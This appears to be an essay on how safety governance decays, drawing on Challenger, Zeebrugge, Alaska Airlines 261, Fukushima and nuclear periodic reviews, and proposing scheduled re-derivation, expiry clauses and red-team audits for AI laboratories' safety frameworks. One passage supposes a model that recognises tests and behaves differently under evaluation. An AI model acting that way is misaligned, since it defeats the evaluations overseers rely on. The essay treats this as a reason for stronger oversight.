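# Scheduled re-derivation of safety strategy and independent audits as safeguards against governance decay in AI laboratories

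## How safety governance decays and what scheduled review is for

Governance decay is the gradual weakening of the rules, reasoning or competence an organisation uses to control a hazard, without any single decision to weaken them. A company can lengthen an inspection interval a little every few years, keep a rule after the reason for it has gone, or give a safety post to someone who has never worked with the equipment. None of these looks like a change of policy at the time. The term has no settled use in the literature. Safety researchers write about drift, migration or normalization, while management scholars write about "institutional drift", as in *Under the radar*.

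AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now have to control a hazard of this kind. Most of the leading ones have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. A typical framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, describes tests for them, and sets out the protections the company should have in place before it goes further. The company writes the framework itself, and senior executives usually approve it, often together with the board of directors. The same people can approve changes to it, including looser rules, and they are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

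The best-documented cases of decay come from older technologies, and four researchers have built influential accounts on them.

### Four accounts of drift

According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. Instead, she found a pattern she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers met an anomaly, judged it safe to fly with, and took the shuttle's safe return as confirmation. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why they did not recognize the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow a flight with damage. Some were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Others came so often that people read the pattern as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

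The anomaly that destroyed Challenger was in the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between segments of the booster rockets. Neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the record back to 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing as the design analysis had predicted. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but management never recommended a redesign. The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with one primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, and nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 NASA accepted that it could not count on the backup ring and moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts whose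 failure alone could destroy the vehicle or kill people. NASA's requirements did not allow such a part without a waiver, which an official signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

Then, in February 1984, a flight returned with erosion in two joints. Thiokol's engineers calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches gone. Based on that 0.005-inch margin, the tracking record for the problem ended with the finding that it was "not a constraint to future launches". Over successive approvals, NASA and Thiokol had gone from expecting no damage to accepting it within a calculated limit.

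Vaughan's account concerns how people judge evidence. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, asked what pushes whole organisations in the same direction. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes staff away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to do the job with less effort. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work, and under these two pressures the variations add up to a migration towards the limit of safe performance, the one boundary that nobody is pushing them away from.

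Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments and companies had made decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable. Each saved cost or time within its own field, and none could see how the savings combined. He argued that layers of defence made this harder to see, because when several barriers guard against the same accident, a breach in one has no visible effect. The barriers therefore tend to deteriorate together under cost pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the migration in a computer simulation. This is some evidence that the mechanism is internally consistent, but it doesn't show how strongly the mechanism operates in any real company.

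On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident as the result of practical drift, a "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in Leemann, 2011, *Practical drift and writing safety rules*). Rules written for the worst case are stricter than an ordinary day requires, so each unit loosens them to get its work done, and nothing bad follows. The danger comes when the units suddenly depend on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, includes "unintentional" in the definition, which seems right because nobody in such a unit thinks of the loosened routine as a violation.

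The safety researcher Sidney Dekker drew these strands together under the name drift into failure. In the case that Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, works through, an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out for want of grease. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew as follows:

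| Year | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (every eight months, with no limit in hours) |

Committees of manufacturers, operators and regulators developed the maintenance standards behind these changes, and each extension was a modest step from the one before. The regulator also agreed to extend the interval between wear checks on the same mechanism from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled lubrication, so by the end maintenance had probably fallen short even of the loosened rule, which qualifies Dekker's claim that nobody broke a rule.

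*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that behaves less predictably than its managers think, and a contribution from the protective structure itself. The last should concern anyone who sets up safety reviews, because committees, approvals and guidance can make an organisation less transparent and so contribute to an accident. The O-ring record contains an almost literal example. Early in 1984, NASA raised the air pressure in the test that checked the booster joints for leaks. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol came to believe that the test was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The main booster joints had shown one anomaly in the first nine flights, but after the change they showed anomalies on more than half the missions.

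Researchers disagree about how much any organisation can do to prevent accidents of this size. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station as high-reliability organisations, which run a hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its complexity would lead one to expect. Their successors credited this record to habits such as treating every small anomaly as a symptom and letting the person who knows most decide in an emergency. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, however good the management, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may even make matters worse by adding complexity.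 Scott Sagan reached a view closer to Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), after examining the safety record of US nuclear weapons. The dispute is unresolved, but it has less bearing on drift, because Perrow's accidents arise from combinations of failures that give little warning. The O-ring problem, by contrast, existed for more than eight years before it killed anyone, and Vaughan points out that a long incubation gives people more chances to intervene. Scheduled review can make use of those chances, but it probably offers much less protection against a sudden accident of Perrow's kind.

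### Three gaps and the safeguard for each

These accounts treat as one problem several failures that need different remedies. In the case Snook describes, practice moved away from the rule. At NASA, and for most of the Alaska Airlines case, the rule changed along with practice, and both moved away from what the hazard required. Another failure in the same histories, which gets less attention, is that the person holding a post no longer has the competence it requires.

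The gap between practice and rule is the easiest to look for. The safeguard is a compliance audit, which checks whether the organisation followed its own rules and could have caught the missing grease. But Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter; civil servants who want to strike need only "work to rule". An auditor who finds a deviation therefore has to ask whether the staff have become careless or the procedure was unworkable from the start.

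A compliance audit cannot close the gap between rule and situation. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* slightly overstates NASA's compliance in its version of Vaughan's account, which says that staff followed every prescribed procedure. The Presidential Commission found that nobody entered the first erosion in the problem-tracking system, as staff did with other flight anomalies, and that the 1983 waiver bypassed the formal control board, although members of the board signed it. If an auditor had found both lapses and NASA had corrected them, the paperwork would have improved, but the shuttle would have gone on flying with the same joint.

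This gap calls for re-derivation, which means working out the safety strategy again from hazards, goals and current evidence instead of updating the parts of the existing text that seem out of date. Every strategy rests on premises, the factual assumptions that it needs to be true, and re-derivation can expose problems with them that an update may miss. When engineers analysed the backup O-ring in 1982 and 1983, they considered the geometry of the joint but left out the effect of temperature on the rubber. An update of their analysis would have refined the geometry. Someone starting again from the question of what could stop the ring from sealing, under all the conditions in which NASA might launch, would have had a fair chance of asking about cold. Challenger's joints were at 31 °F at launch, while the coldest on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F. Outsiders can look for the same gap through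 a substantive audit, which examines whether the rules and the reasoning behind them are adequate to the risk.

At an AI laboratory this is likely to be the widest of the gaps, because the hazard changes with each generation of models. Suppose a framework relies on tests to show when a model has become dangerous. If a later model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in the two, the tests can no longer be relied on for this, yet the laboratory can still run them all on schedule and comply fully with its framework. Or suppose the strategy dates from models that answered one question at a time, and assumes that a person reads each answer before anything happens. That assumption is false for a model that works alone for hours and has access to other computers. AI developers bring out new models within months. Rasmussen complained as early as 1997 that technology was changing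 much faster than management structures and that legislation lagged further still, with American regulators needing six to ten years to develop adequate rules.

Requalification guards against people staying in safety-critical positions after they have lost the competence to hold them. It tests repeatedly whether they are still fit for the position, and they may lose it if they are not. Before Challenger, NASA shifted safety work to contractors to save money, which left many of its own technical experts overseeing that work from a desk, and it cut safety staff while the flight rate rose. Rasmussen saw a similar problem among senior managers, who had come to practise management as a profession without regard to what their organisation did. He cites a marine safety official who feared for safety at sea because banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, were increasingly operating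 the ships. Similarly, an AI executive who understood the models when approving a framework three years ago may not understand the current ones. This lack of competence also undermines the other safeguards, since an audit finding is of little use to an executive who cannot follow it.

### Why good intentions do not close the gaps

The people in these cases were mostly competent and meant well, and their organisations had managers, meetings and reporting systems. Dekker explains the cases by an imbalance in feedback. When an airline lubricates a part less often, it immediately sees the hours and money it saves, but it doesn't see the loss of safety. Each uneventful flight then seems to confirm that the change did no harm.

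Incident reporting does not correct this, because what counts as an incident drifts too. Before 1985, a missed wear check at 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident at Alaska Airlines. By 1996, the airline's approved schedule allowed almost four times as long between checks. No one required the mechanics to record the wear they measured, so even a conscientious manager had no trend to notice.

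Oversight inside the organisation has its own weakness, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but those responsible for oversight depended on the project engineers for information and so inherited their view of the risk. The internal safety office relied on NASA for its money and authority and could not run tests to challenge that view. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely to compensate.

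Rasmussen allowed that safety campaigns counteract cost pressure, but only for as long as someone keeps them going. NASA made sincere and extensive reforms after losing the shuttle Challenger, but Vaughan records that some of the good ones came undone over the following years, before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

A review on a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a problem, which is useful when everyone's sense of what is normal has shifted together. Bringing in people from elsewhere also helps. Dekker recommends rotating staff between similar operations because newcomers can see small steps that insiders have stopped seeing, as quoted in Code Arcana's *A review of Drift Into Failure* (2016).

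Scheduling a review is not enough, however. NASA held a Flight Readiness Review before every launch, with four tiers, a formal procedure and an adversarial style. But the reviews started from the project's earlier assessments and, in Vaughan's word, "ratified" them year after year.

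## Deciding when a review must happen

An event can trigger a review, as every NASA launch triggered a Flight Readiness Review. An organisation can instead schedule a review for a fixed date, or give a permission or policy an expiry date, after which it lapses unless someone renews it. People evade each of these in a different way, so an organisation that sets up reviews needs to know how people could evade the kind it uses.

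### Dates, triggers and expiry clauses

A review with a fixed date begins whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Managers can plan staff and money for it, and an outsider can easily check whether it took place on time. The usual way to evade it is to keep the date but shrink the review, by asking fewer questions or putting new figures into last year's document. Managers can also keep postponing it, each time for a sensible reason, until it is years late but still counted as in progress. Even an honest review may come at the wrong time, since the evidence can change the day after it ends.

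A trigger makes the review happen when the evidence changes. But somebody has to declare that the triggering event has happened, and that person usually knows what problems the declaration will cause. At NASA, nobody entered the first O-ring erosion in the tracking system. Words such as "significant" or "material" in a trigger's definition make it easier to decide that an event does not count. Gradual change may never set off a trigger. At Alaska Airlines, no single extension of the lubrication interval was large enough to look like an event.

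An expiry date puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to continue. Work carries on if a scheduled or triggered review is late, but an expired permission stops it until someone has made the case for renewal. Because stopping is so expensive, there is strong pressure to soften the rule. In the United States, a nuclear plant operator that applies for renewal at least five years before its licence expires may keep running the plant until the regulator decides. Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, ran on this basis from September 2013 until the regulator renewed its licence in 2018. In 2012 Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years, but a 2023 law lets operators exclude some of the time a reactor spent shut down, for example during safety reviews.

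### The ten-year review of nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has the most fully developed system of reviews on a fixed schedule. In its 2013 safety guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a comprehensive review about ten years after a plant starts up and every ten years after that. Routine inspections and special reviews after major events continue in between, but the IAEA warns that these do not always take account of slow change, such as ageing or the combined effect of many modifications. Within ten years, standards, scientific knowledge, and the plant's staff and management are likely to change. With a longer gap, the organisation could also lose the direct experience that people gained in the previous review.

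The operator carries out the review and the regulator checks it. They begin by agreeing on a basis document, which sets the scope, the standards, the method for ranking findings and a cut-off date. Reviewers leave out any new information that arrives after the cut-off, so that all the teams work from the same picture. The teams then examine fourteen "safety factors":

| Area | Safety factors |
|---|---|
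| The plant | Design; actual condition; whether equipment would work in the conditions it may face; ageing |
| Safety analysis | Analysis of set accident scenarios; estimates of accident probability; hazards such as floods |
| Experience | The plant's own safety record; lessons from other plants and from research |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
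| Surroundings | Radiological effect on the environment |

Reviewers compare each factor with current standards as well as the terms of the plant's licence. A compliance audit would cover only the licence, so the periodic review can find weaknesses in a plant that passes the audit.

A team then makes a global assessment of whether weaknesses that are acceptable individually are still acceptable together. The team should include some people who took no part in the earlier reviews. Nobody was in a position to make this assessment before the Zeebrugge ferry capsized.

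For each negative finding, the operator then has to propose an improvement or explain why no reasonable one exists. It also has to justify running the plant until the improvements are in place, and in the longer term if it will never correct some of the weaknesses. The improvements go into a single plan with dates and priorities. Senior managers commit the money and staff, the regulator agrees to the timetable, and the operator should finish most of the work long before the next review. If a finding shows an immediate and significant risk, the operator has to act at once. If the risk is unacceptable, the operator should halt the relevant operations until it has made the change or put adequate interim measures in place.

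This procedure is demanding, but the pressures that cause decay can still weaken it. The IAEA tells operators to drop any improvement that they judge not "reasonable and practicable", and cost is bound to influence that judgement. A review may take up to three years, so its evidence can be almost three years old when it ends. It may also end without a formal decision by the regulator. In that case, the regulator examines the results as part of its regular oversight, according to *Periodic Safety Review process for Nuclear Power Plants*, a statement by WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators.

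The IAEA has sent its member states a draft revision of the guide, titled *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, for comment. The draft keeps the ten-year interval but adds two reasons for it: new information about hazards, and lessons from major events at other nuclear or industrial sites. It also calls for operators to reassess or revalidate any exemptions from code requirements that regulators have accepted. A similar rule, on a much shorter cycle, would have reopened discussion of NASA's 1983 waiver for the O-ring joint.

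### The American case for continuous oversight

The United States does not require periodic safety reviews of its power reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on continuous oversight, and it renews licences on the principle that its regulatory process is adequate to keep operating plants safe. Renewal therefore focuses on ageing and does not reopen the original design. Each renewal can add up to 20 years, with no limit on the number of renewals. Research behind the renewal rule found no technical limit to a plant's life, so when a plant closes depends on the cost of repairs and replacements.

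The NRC oversees plants intensively, with two resident inspectors at each plant and thousands of hours of inspection for every reactor. In its 2025 assessment it placed 90 of 95 reactors in the highest performance category, and the other five had only one or two items of low safety significance to resolve, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) also lists standing programmes for studying accident precursors, collecting operating experience and dealing with generic issues (problems that may affect many plants).

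The argument for continuous programmes is that a regulator should deal with a new hazard when it appears, not leave it for a review up to ten years away. This is a serious argument for AI because the technology changes so quickly. The IAEA accepts that continuous programmes can achieve the same results as periodic reviews if they have enough scope, depth and rigour. They also spread improvements out, whereas a periodic review can leave an operator with many corrections to make at once.

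However, continuous oversight sets no date by which somebody must review the whole, and a regulator can reduce it gradually. The NRC is now cutting its baseline inspections, partly because several areas took a lot of inspection time and produced very few findings. This may well be sensible, since inspectors have limited time and the operators' practices in those areas are strong. But inspectors looking for the wrong things would also report few findings, and NASA similarly took a run of safe flights as confirmation of safety. The NRC has itself considered requiring periodic reviews. An options paper on smaller, non-power reactors proposed replacing their licence expiry dates with either periodic safety reviews or stronger inspection.

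### Fukushima Daiichi

Japan already required several kinds of safety review when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 and three of its reactors melted down. Operators had to carry out a periodic safety review every ten years and an assessment of ageing once a reactor had run for 30 years. Neither review required the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to recalculate the largest tsunami that could reach the site. A month before the accident, the regulator approved another ten years of operation for the plant's oldest reactor.

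Another review did cover tsunamis. In 2006 a government commission revised its earthquake safety guidelines, and the regulator told operators to check their existing plants against them. Government seismologists had already concluded in 2002 that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's northern Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima. TEPCO had this scenario modelled in 2008, and the modelled tsunami reached 15.7 metres at the plant. The company had been assuming a maximum of 5.7 metres, and the ground around the four oldest reactors stood at 10 metres.

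In July 2008 TEPCO's managers decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and to keep the existing figure in the meantime. The final report on the earthquake check, which was to cover tsunamis, was due in 2009, but a Japanese parliamentary commission found in 2012 that TEPCO had postponed it until January 2016. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency power.

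The new evidence did not oblige TEPCO to act, because nobody had decided beforehand what estimate would, so commissioning a study counted as a response. The deadline was not binding either, since the reactors could keep running however late the report was. The regulator also had no clear legal power to make existing plants meet new standards. Japan introduced that power only after the accident.

In TEPCO's defence, the earthquake model was disputed, and a sea wall might not have been ready by 2011. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives in 2025. But uncertainty about the wave was a reason to take cheaper precautions during the study, such as making the emergency power equipment rooms watertight. The owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast, raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in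 2007. The work was unfinished when the tsunami came, and one pump failed, but the others kept working and the plant shut down safely. A trigger is therefore much stronger if the organisation has agreed in advance on a number that sets it off and on precautions that apply while experts argue about the number.

### The review dates that now apply to AI developers

AI developers have had binding review dates only since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws target the largest developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets further review dates that the company can change itself.

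| Source of the date | What comes up for review | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework | 1 year |
| SB 53 | Summary for the state of the risks from models the developer uses internally | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | 1 year |
| EU Code | Safety framework | 12 months |
| EU Code | Report on each of the developer's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions |
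| Anthropic | Risk Report on its public models and the riskiest internal ones | 6 months (it promises one every 3 to 6 months) |

These duties differ in what a review must involve. Under SB 53, a developer must review its framework and update it "as appropriate", so a quick reading that ends in no change may be enough. Signatories of the EU Code must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have adhered to it, and must do so early if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy or their adherence has been or will be materially undermined. The Code's assessment is closer to the nuclear review, although the developer still judges itself.

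Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the company's models and safeguards as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this allowance in July 2026 so that authors would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. The allowance is much shorter than the delay a nuclear review can have. Each report must also review decisions made since the last one. If Anthropic began using one of the riskier models internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given later information.

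Anthropic must publish an analysis ahead of schedule in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or from automated research. In the second case it has 30 days to publish, but the policy sets no deadline for making the determination, so people in the company could know of a risk before the 30 days begin. TEPCO's 2008 estimate was similarly known inside the company but not yet accepted as a finding. A trigger that outsiders could measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, would be harder to postpone but a less precise indicator of danger.

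The Risk Reports apply Anthropic's policy to its models. The policy itself has no fixed review date, and a designated officer proposes changes "as needed". Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company can amend a document this often without re-examining the reasoning behind it as a whole, so the number of versions is poor evidence of review.

None of these arrangements includes an expiry clause. A Californian developer that misses its yearly review risks a fine, but its framework stays in force and its models stay on sale. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluators could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline. Delay would therefore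 favour the developer, the opposite of its effect under an expiry clause.

A laboratory could write an expiry clause for itself. For example, the board's approval of the safety framework could last twelve months, after which the laboratory could release no new model until the board renewed it. Existing models could stay in service, which would limit the disruption from a lapse enough for the board to let one happen. The renewal would need its own evidence, or the board would simply sign on the last day.

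The statutory dates could also disappear if Congress adopts OpenAI's proposal to replace the state laws with a federal one. The proposal includes yearly audits, but Khan notes that it does not specify how often developers must publish transparency reports. She also warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal evaluation methods exist, neither system will work in the meantime.

### How long a defect survives

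A simple calculation shows what an interval buys. Suppose that reviews come every *T* years and that each one finds a given defect with probability *p*, independently of the others. A defect that arises at a random moment waits *T*/2 years on average for the first review. It takes 1/*p* reviews on average to find it, which adds (1/*p* − 1) further intervals. The average survival time is therefore

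*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

A ten-yearly review that finds 90% of defects leaves a defect in place for 6.1 years on average, compared with 1.5 years for a yearly review that finds only half. Even a perfect ten-yearly review would leave a defect in place for five years on average. These figures exclude the time the organisation needs to correct a defect after finding it.

AI capabilities are changing too quickly for 1.5 years to be reassuring. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of about four months from METR's data for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. With the slower figure,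 and reviews that find half of all defects, the numbers are as follows:

| Review interval | Average survival of a defect | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 months | about 23-fold |
| 6 months | 9 months | about 5-fold |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | about 2-fold |

With METR's 89 days, the growth in the top row would be about 70-fold. Longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the strongest models have already reached. The comparison is still useful because many premises of a safety framework concern what a model can do without help. The IAEA chose ten years because the relevant knowledge and conditions were likely to change in that time. By the same reasoning, the interval for an AI laboratory should be a matter of months.

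Shortening the interval can make reviews hurried, and hurried reviews find fewer defects. According to the formula, a three-monthly review that finds half of all defects and a six-monthly review that finds 80% both leave a defect in place for 4.5 months on average. If the three-monthly review finds fewer than half, the six-monthly one is better. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for lengthening its testing interval from three months to six. Triggers let a laboratory keep the thorough review at six months and still respond to a sudden change.

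The weakest assumption in the calculation is that reviews are independent. The same people using the same method will tend to miss the same things, and a defect that the method cannot detect survives every review. Two laboratories with yearly reviews might each find half of their existing defects the first time. In the first laboratory, every defect has an even chance of being found each year, and defects survive 1.5 years on average. In the second, the method detects every defect of some kinds and none of the rest. Their records look identical after the first review, but the second laboratory will never find the remaining half, even with weekly reviews.

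## Deriving the strategy again instead of editing it

Re-derivation is meant to find hazards that an update misses because the old text doesn't mention them. It needs a fixed procedure, since people who merely agree to think afresh will soon be editing the old document.

### The procedure

1. Set the old text aside. It stays in force, but the people who will write the new strategy do not read it until they have finished.
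2. State the goals and the hazards. The board describes the harm that the strategy has to prevent, for example that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. "We run biology tests before each release" would be the wrong kind of statement, because it turns an old rule into a goal.
3. List the premises that a strategy for these hazards would need, for example that staff can shut a model down within minutes.
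4. Test each premise against current evidence. Someone with no stake in the answer looks for evidence against it, and then marks it as supported, refuted or unknown. The new strategy has to work even if the unknown premises are false.
5. Let a fresh team write a strategy from the goals, the hazards and the tested premises. Most members should have had no part in the existing text, but the team also needs a few people who work with the models every day, or it will write rules that nobody can follow.
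6. Compare the new strategy with the old one. The comparison should cover rules that appear in only one of them, thresholds that differ, and premises that the old text needs but nobody listed in step 3.
7. Explain every difference in writing, and have a named person sign each explanation. The world may have changed, the old rule may have been wrong from the start, or the fresh team may have missed something.

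The most valuable result is the list of explained differences between the two strategies, and the fresh team's version may never be adopted. Suppose the old strategy requires two people to approve any copying of a model, and the fresh team leaves this out. Someone investigates and finds that the rule was introduced after an attempted theft three years earlier. The laboratory keeps the rule and records the reason, which it had nearly lost.

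If the fresh team arrives at an existing rule without having seen it, the reasons for the rule probably still hold. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they have spent years in the same company and absorbed its assumptions.

None of the historical precedents includes all seven steps, but each of them tried some.

### Update or redo: the practice of chemical plants

American chemical companies regularly have to choose between editing an old analysis and starting again. A plant that handles highly hazardous chemicals must carry out a process hazard analysis, in which a team asks what could go wrong at each point in the process. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires the employer to compile written safety information about the process before the team begins. A team must then update and "revalidate" the analysis at least every five years. OSHA (2019) told one company that a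 long shutdown could not delay the deadline or restart the five years.

Under the rule quoted in Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements and Expectations for PHA Revalidation*, the purpose of revalidation is to keep the analysis "consistent with the current process". An analysis can meet that standard and still contain a mistake made in the original version. The rule requires the team to include someone who knows the method and someone who knows the process, but it does not require anyone new.

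Companies can revalidate in two ways. In an update, the team revises the previous analysis to account for changes, incidents and new information. In a redo, it starts a new analysis from scratch. According to *Revalidating a Hierarchy of Hazard Controls Analysis* (2023), the 2022 edition of the industry's handbook, *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis*, covers both. A conference paper, *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs*, bases the choice on the quality of the original analysis, whether records of changes and incidents are available, and how consistent the team's expertise and experience have been. An update inherits the weaknesses of the original analysis, so it makes sense only when that analysis was sound and the plant has recorded what has happened since.

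Even a sound original analysis reflects the methods of its time. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, wanted the new edition of the handbook to help teams find elements that earlier analyses had left out or undervalued, such as the location of buildings, human factors and security. The records may also miss changes too gradual for anyone to log. In Chemical Processing's podcast *Revalidating Process Hazard Analysis*, the safety specialist Trish Kerin recommends gathering more data before the team meets and using the meetings to look for this "creeping change".

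By these criteria, most AI laboratories should derive their strategy again. Holden Karnofsky supports the companies' early safety commitments but concedes that they are often vague and lack extensive justification. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases to learn from its faults. That may have been a reasonable way to begin, but it means the original analysis is not good enough to build on indefinitely. The change records are also inadequate, because a model can gain a dangerous ability in training without anyone making a decision that a log would capture.

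A laboratory could still update its strategy between re-derivations. If it reviews the strategy every six months, for example, it could re-derive it at every second review, or sooner if an important premise fails. A fixed rule like this matters because updating the strategy always takes less work at the time than re-deriving it.

### Rival teams: Project Solarium

A single fresh team may still produce only the strategy that its leader favours. In 1953 President Eisenhower used three teams to reconsider American policy towards the Soviet Union, in an exercise that became known as Project Solarium. Hudson (2023), in *Solarium at 70*, describes how the teams worked for six weeks in the basement of the National War College in Washington, each on a position that the administration had assigned to it:

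| Team | Chairman | Assigned position |
|---|---|---|
| A | George Kennan, a diplomat | Contain the Soviet Union, as the previous administration had done |
| B | Major General James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet sphere and threaten a major military response if the Soviets crossed it |
| C | Vice Admiral Richard Connolly | "Roll back" Soviet gains by military, covert and other means |

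A competent team worked out each option in detail, so nobody could reject an alternative merely because it was sketchy. The teams presented their findings to Eisenhower in person on 16 July. The State Department's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) also list the vice-president, the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, and the budget director among those present. The people who would have to carry out and fund the strategy therefore heard the same arguments at the same time. In October the administration adopted a new policy paper, NSC 162/2. A 1956 article in *Fortune* concluded that the outcome had combined the positions of teams A and B.

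Solarium, however, was an incomplete re-derivation. The official summary in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953) shows that team A was given its premises along with its policy. The team was to assume that time favoured the free world, provided it kept up its strength, and that Soviet power would decline until it was no longer a threat. Much depended on these assumptions, but the team was not asked to test them.

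Team A kept the framework of the existing policy paper, NSC 153/1, but decided that the paper needed significant improvements. It found that the paper lacked a policy on human resources, left unclear how far American security depended on allies, and gave no guidance on preparing industry for war. It also estimated that its own programme would cost about $40 billion a year or somewhat more, and would exceed the planned budget during the build-up. A good update could have produced these useful findings too. Team A was also hardly a fresh team. Kennan had formulated containment, and the memorandum in which Eisenhower set up the project recommended him for a task that required "intimate understanding" of past policies.

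Solarium's high reputation is also recent. Hudson points out that most of the documents stayed secret for more than 30 years and that no administration, including Eisenhower's own, ever adopted the method as a standard procedure. Many scholars believe the exercise strongly influenced Eisenhower's strategy, although nobody can say what he would have decided without it. An AI laboratory could copy the rival teams and the direct briefing, but it should let each team question its premises and should set the date of the next exercise before the current one ends.

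### The yearly challenge to the US nuclear stockpile

The law requires the US nuclear weapons laboratories to hold a regular challenge. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992, so weapon designers lost the evidence that had been the final check on their work. In 1995 President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of whether each type of weapon was still safe and reliable, and Congress later made this a legal duty. The directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the commander of the US strategic forces carry out the assessment.

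*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the cycle at Los Alamos. Managers draft a report on each weapon and revise it several times. In February the director appoints a red team of experts from all three laboratories, whose job is to attack the reasoning. The team reads the drafts, interviews staff and reports in August. Separately, teams from Livermore assess Los Alamos's weapons. By the end of September the director has to sign a letter stating whether a nuclear test is necessary and whether the scientific tools are adequate, and summarising the findings of the red team and the Livermore teams.

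The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the red teams to "subject such matters to challenge". The secretaries of defence and energy must pass each director's report to the president unchanged, although they may add comments. The directors must also report anything that impairs their ability to judge the weapons. An AI laboratory could easily adopt all of this. One named executive would sign a judgement on the safety strategy that included the critics' findings, and nobody could edit it before it reached the board.

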